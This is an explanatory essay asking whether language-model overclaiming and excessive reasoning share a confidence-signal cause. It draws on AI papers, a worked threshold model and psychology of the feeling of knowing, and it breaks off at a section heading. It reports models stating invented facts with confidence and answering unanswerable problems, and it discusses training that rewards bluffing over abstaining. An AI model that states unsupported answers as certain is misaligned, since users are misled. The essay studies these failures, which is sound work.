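# Do AI overconfidence and endless deliberation share one cause?

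## The two failures and the question of a common cause

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Such models have two well-known faults that look like opposites. They sometimes assert things without good grounds, and they sometimes keep working long after it has stopped helping. People do both too, some because of brain injury or illness, and psychologists were studying this decades before language models existed. Whether the two faults have one cause, in people or in machines, is an open question.

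In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked several chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model working without web search, answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard University, 2005. Both the title and the year were wrong. The correct year was 2001.

The opposite fault, too much deliberation, occurs in simple addition. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?*, gave Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning eight numbers to add: 45, 78, 23, 91, 67, 34, 89 and 12. The model checked each partial sum by splitting it into tens and units, repeated the whole sum, then added the numbers a third time in different pairs. It reached the correct total, 439, but used 4,837 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Plain Phi-4, which lacks the extra training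 in reasoning, reached the same total in 272 tokens.

Both failures seem to be mistakes about when one knows enough to stop. DeepSeek-R1 stopped before it knew enough, while Phi-4-reasoning continued after it already did. Suppose a thinker has a confidence signal, meaning an internal state that tracks how likely its current answer is to be right and can influence what it does next. A fault in the signal, or in how the thinker uses it, could then make it answer too early on one occasion and too late on another.

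Some work on language models points toward a common cause. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) proposes that a model first forms a level of confidence, and then a threshold on that level selects an action. Its evidence concerns abstention (declining to answer, for example with "I don't know"), but it suggests that decisions to verify a step, backtrack or abandon a line of reasoning plausibly depend on similar monitoring. *Don't Overthink It* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, attributes some repeated checking to low confidence in intermediate results. Neither paper claims that the two faults share a cause.

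Resemblance between the two failures is weak evidence of a common cause, because similar failures can have different causes. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) treats false statements and excessive reasoning as separate failures. The two might not share a signal. If they do, that signal might be inaccurate, carry too little information, be compared with a badly set threshold or go unused.

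### How a reasoning model produces an answer

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. A reasoning model generates all its output this way, starting with a reasoning trace in which it tries steps, checks them and sometimes changes course. It then writes the final answer, whose probabilities depend on the whole trace as well as the question.

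Stopping also depends on next-token probabilities. The trace normally ends when the model produces a closing marker, and the probability of that marker depends on the text so far. Unless the operator limits the trace's length or adds a separate controller, nothing outside the model ends the reasoning. A confidence signal could therefore in principle govern stopping by making the marker more or less likely. But the marker's probability could just as well depend on habits of phrasing or length that have little to do with whether the answer is right.

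Training shapes those habits. Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text. They then often use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, a scoring rule rewards some of them, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to DeepSeek-R1. For a mathematics problem, the rule can simply check whether the final answer matches the known correct one, as *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) describes. *Native Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that such training reinforces any trace that yields a correct answer. A correct answer therefore gets the same reward whether the model knew it or guessed, and whether the trace contains ten useless checks or none.

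Kalai and colleagues compare the situation with an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A student with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average by guessing and zero by leaving a blank, so guessing is better however small *p* is. If a wrong answer instead loses *c* points, answering earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) points on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds *c*/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of three points, the student should answer only when more than 75% sure.

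That 75% is a simple example of a stopping threshold, the level of confidence at which a thinker stops and answers. In the exam, the alternative to answering is to leave a blank, while during reasoning it may be to check again, which takes time. The sum also shows that a false answer does not by itself reveal a faulty signal, since a model with an accurate estimate of *p* could still answer every question because that scores best under the first marking scheme.

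### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers cannot observe a confidence signal just by reading an answer. They mostly rely on one of three measures.

Token probability uses the probabilities the model assigned while producing the answer. For a multiple-choice question, these can be the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D. For a longer answer, Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that length alone does not lower the score. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the score is the cube root of their product, 0.36, or about 0.71. This score describes how readily the model produces those particular words, not the chance that the answer is right. For that reason, Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, calls token probability a fluency measure, but still finds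 it useful as a graded confidence variable.

A stated percentage is a number, such as "80%", that the model writes when asked for an answer and the probability that it is correct. This method works even when a company gives outsiders no access to token probabilities. However, the percentage is itself generated text, so training on how people talk about certainty can shape it, and it may not match whatever inside the model affects its choices.

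Agreement across repeated samples can measure a model's confidence without relying on the model's own report. One asks the same question many times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the most common answer appears. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines the score as that share, so seven matching answers out of ten give 0.7. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) notes a similar theory of human confidence, in which certainty comes from the consistency of the candidate answers a person generates internally. But agreement can also mislead, because a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it in every sample.

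The measures do not always agree, and which one looks best depends on the test. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found token probability the best calibrated and stated numbers the worst on multiple-choice questions. Kim and Kang measured token probability for the same answers while changing only the text that came before them. The average score rose from 0.149 after a bare question to 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. These numbers may therefore reflect the confidence signal without being the signal itself, and a number can predict correctness without influencing what the model does. Researchers can test for influence with activation steering, in which they add a chosen direction to the model's internal activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

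### When good calibration tells you nothing

Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them are correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever the average confidence. A model can easily have one without the other.

Take two models that answer the same ten questions. Each gets the same six right and four wrong.

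| | Confidence when right (6 answers) | Confidence when wrong (4 answers) | Average confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% | 85% | 91% | 0.37 | 1.0 |

The calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. For Model B, the gap is 5 points on six answers and 85 points on four, which averages to 37 points. The discrimination score (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect.

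Model A is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding when to stop, because any threshold makes it answer either all ten questions or none. Model B is badly overconfident, yet a threshold of 90% would let through its six right answers and hold back its four wrong ones. Lowering all of Model B's readings by 55 points, to 40% and 30%, would not change how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, but the model would then never answer at the 90% threshold.

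Cacioli uses a similar pair of imaginary models to argue that calibration scores can rank the wrong one higher. Discrimination can also vary by subject within a single model. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026), a collection of answers and stated confidence from 33 models, one model scored 0.712 overall, but 0.889 on applied subjects and 0.485 in natural science, which is about chance. Such a model's confidence could help it decide when to stop deliberating on some questions but not on others.

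### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had terms for this well before language models existed. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divide thinking into two levels. The object level does the work, such as searching memory for a name, and the meta-level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring carries information from the object level to the meta-level, and control lets the meta-level start, continue or end a process at the object level. They compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Speaking gives you no information about the other end, so control needs monitoring.

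Monitoring and control can fail separately. *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery* (2026), which applies the framework to language models, distinguishes systems that register their own accuracy but don't act on it from systems that follow a blanket policy, such as always answering, without telling right outputs from wrong ones. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* that current models often resemble the first kind.

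People monitor, among other things, their feeling of knowing, the sense that they know something, which can come before they recall it or without their recalling it at all. Nelson and Narens built partly on a 1965 finding by the psychologist J. T. Hart that people who failed to recall an answer could still judge, better than chance, whether they would recognise it later. Cao and colleagues use the term for a score that a language model gives before it attempts a problem. This use is loose, because the human judgement usually concerns something a person has already tried and failed to recall.

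The 1990 framework has separate thresholds for continuing a search and for giving an answer it finds, which complicates any simple common-cause explanation. A strong feeling of knowing keeps a person searching, while high confidence in a retrieved answer lets the search end. Greater confidence can therefore lead to carrying on or stopping, depending on what the confidence is about. Nelson and Narens also report that the judgements people make before, during and after learning correlate only weakly with each other, and they suspect that more than one dimension underlies them. Anyone who proposes a single signal has to say which of these judgements it is supposed to drive.

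Two clinical conditions show stronger forms of these failures. In confabulation, which can follow certain kinds of brain damage, people make false statements, usually about their memories, without intending to deceive or noticing the error. In compulsive checking, a common symptom of obsessive-compulsive disorder, people repeatedly check something they have already checked, such as a lock or a stove.

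### What counts as each failure

Overclaiming means asserting an answer, a memory or a completed task with more confidence than the evidence supports. It differs from "hallucination", the usual word for false statements by language models. A lucky guess that a model presents as certain is an overclaim, but it isn't a hallucination because it is true. "Hallucination" can also cover a false answer that the model gave with appropriate doubt, which is an error but not an overclaim.

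Lying is also different, because a liar believes that a statement is false and makes it in order to deceive. An invented dissertation title is not evidence of that belief or that intent. The students in the exam analogy are bluffing. They give answers they have little confidence in, so they overclaim even though their private sense of doubt may be accurate. A model could be doing something similar, and its answer would look the same as one accompanied by a falsely high confidence signal.

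Endless deliberation is reasoning or checking that continues after it has stopped improving the result. Long reasoning is not always endless deliberation. In another example from Srivastava and colleagues, Phi-4-reasoning sorted a list by handling the negative and positive numbers separately. It used 312 tokens where plain Phi-4 used 89, and both got the order right, but the longer answer included steps that a reader could check and that lower the risk of error on harder lists. Hu and colleagues report that, across many studies, accuracy first rises with the length of reasoning and then falls.

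*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) divides a reasoning trace at the point where it first reaches the correct answer. Reasoning after that point is "verbose" if the model keeps the answer and "harmful" if the model ends up replacing it with a wrong one. Applying this definition requires the answer key, which the model doesn't have, and rechecking an answer that is 70% likely to be right may be well worthwhile. The first recheck of the sum to 439 was defensible for that reason, but by the third there was little reason to check again, because every earlier result had agreed. The extreme case is the repetition loop, in which a model repeats the same text or step without progress and may never reach an answer.

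*Revisiting Overthinking in Long Chain-of-Thought from the Perspective of Self-Doubt* (2025) separates overlong traces that keep verifying correct information from those that are long for other reasons. It uses "self-doubt" to describe a pattern in the text. The same caution applies to the "compulsion" to resume reasoning that Hu and colleagues describe in a model told to answer directly, and to claims that chatbots confabulate. Clinical words are used of models only to compare functions, such as a check that fails to end the checking. They are not diagnoses, and they do not imply that a model feels the distress of a patient who keeps checking the stove. Even "monitoring" may refer to different mechanisms in people and models. Steyvers and Peters note that human confidence is usually thought to rest on a separate evaluation of one's own thinking, which language models may not form unless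 a prompt asks for it.

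## What one confidence signal could and could not explain

A simple mathematical model can show what a shared confidence signal would predict. In it, a thinker gathers evidence for an answer step by step, bases its confidence on that evidence, and answers once its confidence reaches a threshold. The model doesn't specify how the thinker does this, so it can describe a person or a machine.

The idea comes from statistics, where it was used early on to check the quality of factory goods. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out a test with no fixed sample size. After each observation, the tester calculates how much more likely the results so far are under one hypothesis than under another, and stops when this ratio passes an upper or lower limit. In a companion article, *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945), Wald let investigators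 decide what risk of a wrong decision to accept. Psychologists later borrowed the procedure. According to Malhotra, Leslie and colleagues (2017), in *Time-varying decision boundaries*, the most widely used account of human decision-making has the same form.

### A worked example

The model measures evidence in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds that an answer is right. Even odds have log-odds of 0, a 73% chance has log-odds of 1, and a 90% chance has 2.2. On this scale, independent pieces of evidence add up. Malhotra and colleagues give the example of a financial adviser who watches an asset's price go up or down and must decide whether its value is rising overall. If rising assets go up in 70% of observations and falling assets in 30%, every "up" adds 0.85 to the log-odds and every "down" subtracts 0.85. An adviser who has seen three more ups than downs is 93% sure, whether that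 took three observations or 103.

The thinker's confidence depends on the evidence as follows:

felt confidence = gain × evidence + bias

"Felt confidence" here means the reading of the confidence signal, in a person or a machine. An accurate signal has a gain of 1 and a bias of 0. Suppose that evidence grows by 0.5 at each step and that the threshold is 90%, or 2.2. With an accurate signal, the thinker is just below the threshold after four steps, at 2.0, and passes it after five, at 2.5. It stops there, about 92% sure, and answers given at that level of confidence are right about 92% of the time.

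A bias of +1.5 makes the odds look 4.5 times better than they are, so the thinker stops at step 2. It feels 92% sure but is right only 73% of the time, so it overclaims. With a bias of −1.5, it stops at step 8, three steps later than it needed to, when it feels 92% sure but is right 98% of the time. A negative bias makes deliberation endless only if the evidence stops growing before felt confidence reaches the threshold. If this thinker's evidence could never rise above 3.5, its felt confidence would stay at 2.0 or below, short of the threshold.

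A low gain has a similar effect. With a gain of 0.25 and evidence that cannot rise above 4, felt confidence never exceeds 73%, so the thinker never stops, even though the answer is 98% likely to be right. A gain above 1 has the opposite effect. With a gain of 2, the thinker stops at step 3, feeling 95% sure but being right 82% of the time. Counting repeated checks as independent evidence can produce a gain this high, since adding the same numbers in the same way may repeat the same mistake.

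| Signal | Threshold | Stops at | Felt confidence | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 90% | Step 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Bias +1.5 | 90% | Step 2 | 92% | 73% |
| Bias −1.5 | 90% | Step 8 | 92% | 98% |
| Gain 0.25, evidence capped at 4 | 90% | Never | At most 73% | Up to 98% |
| Accurate | 70% | Step 2 | 73% | 73% |
| Accurate | 99% | Step 10 | 99% | 99% |

The last two rows change only the threshold. At 70%, the thinker stops at step 2, as it did with a bias of +1.5, and is right just as often, but its signal is now accurate, at 73%. So a thinker can stop early without being falsely confident. It would still overclaim if it stated its answer flatly, like the students who bluff in an exam, but not if it said "probably". At 99%, the thinker deliberates longer, and if the evidence stopped growing at 4, it would go on forever, even though its signal would be accurate, at 98%.

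Knowing only how long the thinker took and how often it was right is not enough to tell a positive bias from a low threshold. Reports of confidence help, but common ways of analysing them can mix up the two parts of the model. *Dynamic influences on static measures of metacognition* found that M-ratio, a standard score for how well people's confidence tracks their accuracy, also changes with response caution, which is how much evidence people require before they respond. Two people's confidence signals could therefore appear to differ in quality when only their thresholds differ.

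### Knowing when to give up

So far, the thinker can stop only by becoming sure enough of an answer. If the question has no answer, no candidate can gain lasting support, so an accurate confidence signal stays below the threshold however long the thinker continues. The thinker deliberates endlessly, even though nothing is wrong with its confidence, because it lacks a give-up rule, a second rule that ends the search without an answer.

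Low confidence alone is a poor reason to give up, because confidence is low at the start of any hard problem. A better rule is to give up when progress is too slow, for example when felt confidence has risen by less than 1 over five steps. On the question in the worked example, confidence rises by 2.5 in that time and the thinker answers. On an unanswerable question, it gives up at step 5. A constant bias doesn't affect this rule, because it cancels out when one reading is subtracted from another. But a low gain, which caused endless deliberation before, now causes needless abstention. With a gain of 0.25, confidence rises by only 0.6 in five steps, so the thinker gives up on an answer that is 92% likely to be right.

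In *Conformal Thinking*, Wang, Suresh and colleagues (2026) built a rule of this kind for reasoning models. An outside program tracks a measure of confidence while the model reasons, and stops the model if the measure is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. The lower threshold rises as the trace gets longer, because a fixed one would stop the model only when reasoning made confidence fall. Wang and colleagues point out that an earlier method with only an upper threshold wasted many tokens on hard datasets, where confidence never reached the threshold on most problems.

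An accurate estimate of whether the current answer is right is not enough to decide whether to keep reasoning. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) show in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that the decision also depends on how likely the model is to be right if it continues. For example, two reasoning traces might each have a 50% chance of ending correctly if continued. If the current answer is 75% likely to be right in the first trace and 25% likely in the second, the first should stop and the second should continue.

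The probability that a model's current answer is right can differ widely from the probability that it will be right if it continues. Zhou and colleagues took 90 points at which a small reasoning model had a correct answer and inserted a sentence announcing an error and giving a wrong answer instead. The model was right 32.2% of the time when they forced it to answer at once and 93.6% of the time when they let it continue. A rule that gave up when confidence in the current answer dropped would have abandoned most of those problems, even though the model could still solve them. A single signal can serve both purposes only if the two probabilities usually rise and fall together.

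Time spent deciding matters too. Malhotra and colleagues calculated the best policy for a decision-maker who faces a mixture of problems and wants to earn as much as possible per unit of time. Half the problems were like the adviser's 70/30 assets, and half were coin flips that more observations could not settle. The best threshold started at a lead of four observations and fell to zero by the 44th observation. The longer a problem stayed undecided, the more likely it was to be a coin flip, so eventually it was best to guess.

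When Malhotra and colleagues added an option to pass, the best policy was to pass after a long wait had produced little evidence either way. A wrong answer delayed the next problem by 150 steps. Passing was worthwhile if it caused a delay of 20 steps, but not if it caused a delay of 40. It was never worthwhile when all problems were equally hard, because the next one would take just as long. In *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a model of economic choice, people can similarly lower the level of confidence they require as deliberation goes on. The falling threshold ends deliberation by allowing answers that have little support.

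Language models often seem to lack a good rule for when to give up. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025), Fan, Li and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 "What is the value of a?" with no other information. It wrote thousands of tokens and answered 2. They also removed a necessary number from 582 school mathematics problems. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens on the complete problems to 3,246 on the incomplete ones, and it declined to answer only 16.5% of the incomplete ones. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, wrote about 200 tokens in both cases and declined 46.9%. Fan and colleagues blame the way developers train reasoning models, but such training does not always make a model abstain less. OpenAI's o1, also a reasoning model, declined 55.7% of the incomplete problems, although it too wrote more than twice as much on them as on the complete ones.

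*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) separates unanswerable questions from those that have an answer beyond the model's reach, such as a very hard mathematics problem. The model trained in that work outputs "I don't know" for both. This is reasonable for deciding when to stop, since thinking longer would not help with either. But a user would still want to know which kind of question they had asked, because a stronger model could answer only the second kind.

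### Five possible explanations

The model suggests four ways in which one signal could be involved in both failures. The remaining possibility is that they share no signal.

On the bias account, a single confidence signal is too high when a thinker overclaims and too low when it deliberates endlessly. The philosopher William Hirstein draws a similar contrast between overconfidence and overprudence. On the weak-signal account, the signal carries too little information about which answers are right, so it errs in different directions on different questions. On the threshold account, the signal is sound, but the thinker requires too little or too much confidence before answering. On the decoupling account, the signal is also sound, but it does not control what the thinker does. On the separate-causes account, the two failures come from processes that share no confidence signal, so fixing one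 might not help the other.

| Account | Reported confidence | Both failures in one thinker | Effect of changing the signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Too high when overclaiming, too low when deliberating endlessly | Only if the bias changes between occasions or subjects | Raising it shortens deliberation and increases overclaiming; lowering it does the reverse |
| Weak signal | Differs little between right and wrong answers, though the average may be accurate | Expected, on different questions | Raising or lowering it trades one failure for the other; making it more informative reduces both |
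| Threshold | Accurate, but the thinker stops at too low or too high a level | Only if the threshold changes, for instance with the stakes or with time | Moves the stopping point, but makes accurate reports inaccurate |
| Decoupling | Accurate, but at odds with behaviour | Possible, even on one question | Changes reports but not stopping |
| Separate causes | A fault seen in one failure predicts nothing about the other | No more often than other shared causes, such as low ability, would produce | Changes one failure at most |

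These predictions assume that a thinker's reports reflect its signal, which is not always true. The accounts can also be true together, as when a thinker has both a weak signal and a low threshold.

The last column gives the best test of a common cause. If one change to the signal makes a thinker answer sooner and overclaim more, and the opposite change makes it deliberate longer and overclaim less, that would be strong evidence against the separate-causes account. It would not distinguish between the bias, weak-signal and threshold accounts, because the signal controls stopping in all three. The change would also have to be specific to the signal, because an intervention that made a model more likely to end any piece of text would shorten its reasoning without changing its confidence.

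Tests on questions with missing information already give the decoupling account some support. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) used another language model to judge from the reasoning trace whether the tested model had noticed that something was missing. They then checked whether the tested model declined to answer. After reinforcement learning on such questions, a version of Qwen3 noticed the gap in 77.8% of cases but declined in only 63.6%, so in at least 14% of cases it noticed the gap and answered anyway. It failed to notice the gap in another 22%, which decoupling does not explain.

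A remark in a reasoning trace, however, is not a direct measurement of a confidence signal. A model may write that a number is missing and then adopt an assumption that seems good enough. Studies of internal activity measure the signal more directly. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes work by Liu and colleagues, who found an internal signal of whether a mathematics problem was answerable. The signal grew stronger during the reasoning trace, but the models often represented a problem as unsolvable and still did not decline to answer it. They also had low confidence in abstaining, so they may simply not have reached a threshold for doing so. That may explain the result as well as a complete disconnection between the signal and their behaviour would. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) therefore tests whether the internal feature that marks problems as impossible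 drives the model's behaviour, using mathematics and coding problems that have no valid answer by a formal rule.

In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) used an external program to stop a model's reasoning when it showed signs of missing information. They collected 102 phrases that models tend to write when information is missing, such as "impossible to determine", and recorded how often each model used them on sound questions. The program halts a trace when the phrases become unusually frequent, and it limits how often sound questions are interrupted. The method saved tokens on ill-posed questions, most clearly in mathematics. The traces therefore contain enough information to end many pointless searches, but the models do not make full use of it.

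### Both failures in one thinker

A uniform bias cannot make a thinker stop too early and continue too long on the same question at the same moment, because the bias would have to be both positive and negative. Stopping too early requires a positive bias, which puts felt confidence above the threshold while the evidence is still below it, whereas continuing too long requires a negative bias, which keeps felt confidence below the threshold when the evidence is already above it.

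Yet a reasoning trace can contain a statement that an answer is certainly right, followed by another check of that answer. If the statement is an overclaim and the check is useless, the two failures occur together. A single signal could still be involved if asserting and stopping have separate thresholds, as in Nelson and Narens's framework. For example, a thinker might assert any answer held with more than 70% confidence but keep checking until confidence reached 99%. Without separate thresholds, asserting and checking must depend on different signals, or at least one of them must not depend on the signal.

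A bias could produce both overconfidence and endless deliberation if its direction changed from one occasion to another. It might raise confidence on history questions and lower it on arithmetic, or its direction might depend on how the question is worded. The bias account then needs to explain what changes the direction. If the changes follow no pattern, they are noise, and the bias account is the same as the weak-signal account.

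A noisy signal produces both failures, on different questions, even without any overall bias. Suppose its error is +1.5 on one question and −1.5 on another. The thinker stops at step 2 on the first and at step 8 on the second, as in the table, although the average error is zero. A general increase in confidence cannot solve the problem. Adding 1.5 to every reading would correct the error on the second question, but the thinker would then answer the first before gathering any evidence.

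*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) gives another reason to expect a pattern in these errors. It considers people who have taken a quiz but do not yet know their scores. Each has a gut feeling about the score, which is accurate on average but noisy, so a sensible person combines it with what they expected before the quiz. Suppose someone expected 5 out of 10 and gives the two equal weight. If the true score is 9, their estimate will on average be 7, and if the true score is 1, it will be 3. People will therefore underestimate themselves on easy quizzes and overestimate themselves on hard ones, even if they have no tendency to flatter themselves. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev and colleagues, 1994) had already used error in judgement to reconcile apparently conflicting findings of too much and too little confidence.

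Applied to stopping, Moore and Healy's theory predicts overclaiming on hard questions and excessive checking on easy ones. Questions about an obscure dissertation title and the sum of eight small numbers fit this pattern rather well, but each is a single example from a different model. The theory covers estimates of a score and does not address when people stop thinking, so it supports the weak-signal account only if the same estimates control stopping.

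Incomplete problems are a better comparison because the same models fail on them in both ways. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) removed either a premise or the goal from mathematics problems and tested whether reasoning models asked for the missing information. When a premise was missing, models that did not ask produced much longer traces. When the goal was missing, hallucination accounted for 95% of the failures. This fits the weak-signal account in that the same model shows each failure on different questions. But random noise would not make the type of failure depend so closely on what was missing. Two separate processes, one for filling in goals and one for searching for premises, would explain this pattern at least as well.

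When asked "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 deliberated for far too long and then asserted something it had no grounds for. A constant bias in the confidence signal does not easily explain this, since a large positive bias should have ended the search early and a negative one should have prevented the answer. A confidence threshold that falls during deliberation can explain it. An accurate signal would stay low, but the threshold would eventually drop to its level, and the model would state its guess as a fact. Decoupling can also explain it if the reasoning trace ended because of its length or phrasing and the model then answered because training had rewarded answers.

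### What results from people can show about models

The same equation can describe a person and a language model that work in completely different ways. The two-stage framework in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, for example, describes the problem the system solves and the components the solution needs, but not how a model carries out that solution internally.

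Even in people, a model can fit the data well without proving that confidence controls when they stop deliberating. Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, asked four people to judge which way a cloud of moving dots was drifting. The participants moved a handle to one of four targets to report both their choice and whether their confidence was high or low. A model with a single stream of evidence explained the choices, the time they took and the confidence. But in that model, the decision ends when the accumulated evidence reaches a limit, not when confidence does. Confidence also depends on the time taken, since the same evidence means less if it took longer to collect.

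The difference matters for the question of a common cause because, if the evidence determines both when a person stops deciding and how confident they are, confidence and stopping time will be closely related, but changing confidence alone will not change when the person stops. Van den Berg and colleagues also note that other psychologists dispute the single-source view and think confidence and choice draw on partly different evidence.

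Results from people can still show what is possible, for instance that a thinker can have accurate confidence and fail to act on it. They can also suggest what to measure in a model and which explanations to compare. If a brain injury caused overclaiming but left checking normal, that would be evidence that one can change without the other in people. It would not show the same for a language model, which learned from human writing and then from rewards for correct answers. Similarly, a shared signal in the human brain would be a reason to look for one in a model, but only experiments on the model could establish that it was there.

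## How confidence governs answering, searching and checking in healthy people

Confidence influences what healthy people do next. They search longer for an answer they feel they know, spend less time rethinking an answer that feels right, and ask for more information when they are unsure. But they base their confidence on clues that can mislead them, and repeated checking can make them less sure.

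### The feeling of knowing

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, asked people to recall the answer to a question. If they failed, they judged whether they would recognise it (their "feeling of knowing") and then took a multiple-choice test. Hart found in two experiments, with 22 and 16 participants, that people make this judgement better than chance.

Hart proposed that memory has a monitor that detects whether an answer is stored, even when the person can't retrieve it. This would save people from searching for answers that aren't there. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares the monitor to the directory of a computer disk, which lists the files without opening them, but doubts that people have such a monitor. On the rival view, people have no direct access to what is stored and must guess from clues.

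One such clue is how familiar the question looks. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) trained people on unfamiliar multiplication problems such as 23 × 27. Before answering each one, people quickly judged whether they could retrieve the answer from memory or would have to work it out. They seemed to judge well, but the problems whose answers they knew were also the ones they had seen most often. To separate familiarity from knowledge, Reder and Ritter varied how often people saw the parts of a problem independently of how often they saw the whole problem. The feeling of knowing followed exposure to the parts more closely than it followed knowledge of the answer. Someone who had often seen 23 and 27 in other problems could feel that they knew 23 × 27 without having learned it.

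Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, found a similar separation when people used the first item of a pair as a cue to recall the second. Having earlier rated the cue for pleasantness strengthened people's feeling that they knew the second item but did not help them recall it. When they had generated the second item themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better but felt no surer of knowing it.

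Koriat's theory is that the feeling of knowing depends on how much comes to mind during the search, and how easily, whether or not it is correct. To test this, he showed 30 students 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After 18 seconds of a distracting colour-naming task, the students reported as many letters as they could. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and tried to pick it. Koriat asked for a rating every time because earlier researchers had often asked only after wrong answers, which tells people that they were wrong.

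| Letters reported | Average feeling of knowing (0–100) | Correct recognition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 12% |
| 1 | 21 | 53% |
| 2 | 40 | 51% |
| 3 | 64 | 70% |
| 4 | 88 | 90% |

These totals include wrong letters. Koriat also compared responses with the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. In 19 of 20 comparisons, the response with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing, although recognition was usually worse. On two occasions a student reported four letters that were all wrong, and the average rating was 90. Both students had retrieved a complete memory of the string from the previous trial.

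The feeling was still a good guide overall, because 89% of the letters that students reported were correct. When most of what comes to mind is right, how much comes to mind is a reasonable substitute for how accurate it is. The feeling can mislead when what comes to mind is mostly wrong. In an earlier experiment, Koriat had people match pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages, and deliberately included many items on which people tended to prefer the wrong match. On those items, higher ratings went with more errors.

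Familiarity and accessibility can both affect confidence, with familiarity perhaps mattering more in the first moments. Neither produces a constant bias. Both are useful clues on ordinary questions but misleading on questions that happen to be familiar or to bring wrong material to mind. This pattern is closer to the weak-signal account.

People search longer when they feel more strongly that they know the answer, as Nelson and Narens's framework implies. Nelson and colleagues found that this relationship was substantial when people gave no answer, but absent or reversed when they guessed wrongly, perhaps because a guess brings its own confidence. If so, the same misleading clue could cause either prolonged searching or overconfidence. A person who falsely feels that they know a name will keep searching if nothing comes to mind, but if a wrong name does, they may be too confident in it.

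### Feeling right and thinking again

The psychologist Valerie Thompson and her colleagues study the feeling of rightness, which is how right the first answer that comes to mind feels. In the usual method, which Wang and Thompson describe in *Fluency and Feeling of Rightness*, people give a quick, intuitive answer to a reasoning problem and rate how right it feels. They then solve the problem again with no time limit, and the researchers measure how long they take. Across several kinds of problem, the more right the first answer felt, the less time people spent rethinking it and the less often they changed it.

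*Meta-Reasoning* (Ackerman and Thompson, 2017) compares this monitoring to a thermostat, which registers the temperature and can start or stop the furnace. The comparison also extends to errors, since a thermostat next to a radiator will turn off the heating in a cold house. Similarly, the feeling of rightness can lead people to stop thinking too early, because it depends heavily on how quickly an answer comes to mind, whether or not the answer is right. In a well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

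*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people could reply "I don't know" but did so less often on the kind of problem they were worse at. On misleading problems like the bat and ball, they declined to answer only 7% of the time, although their success rate was about 35%. On word puzzles without a trap, they declined about 25% of the time, and 55% of the answers they gave were right.

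How right an answer feels seems to depend on how quickly people think of it, rather than how quickly they enter it. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* (Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang, 2023) reports two experiments that changed how long it took people to enter an answer once they had thought of it. This made no difference to how right the answer felt or how much people reflected on it.

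That result concerns the source of the feeling. The link between the feeling and rethinking time is still a correlation, because a hard problem could weaken the feeling and lengthen the rethinking without the weaker feeling causing the longer rethinking.

### Accepting less as time passes

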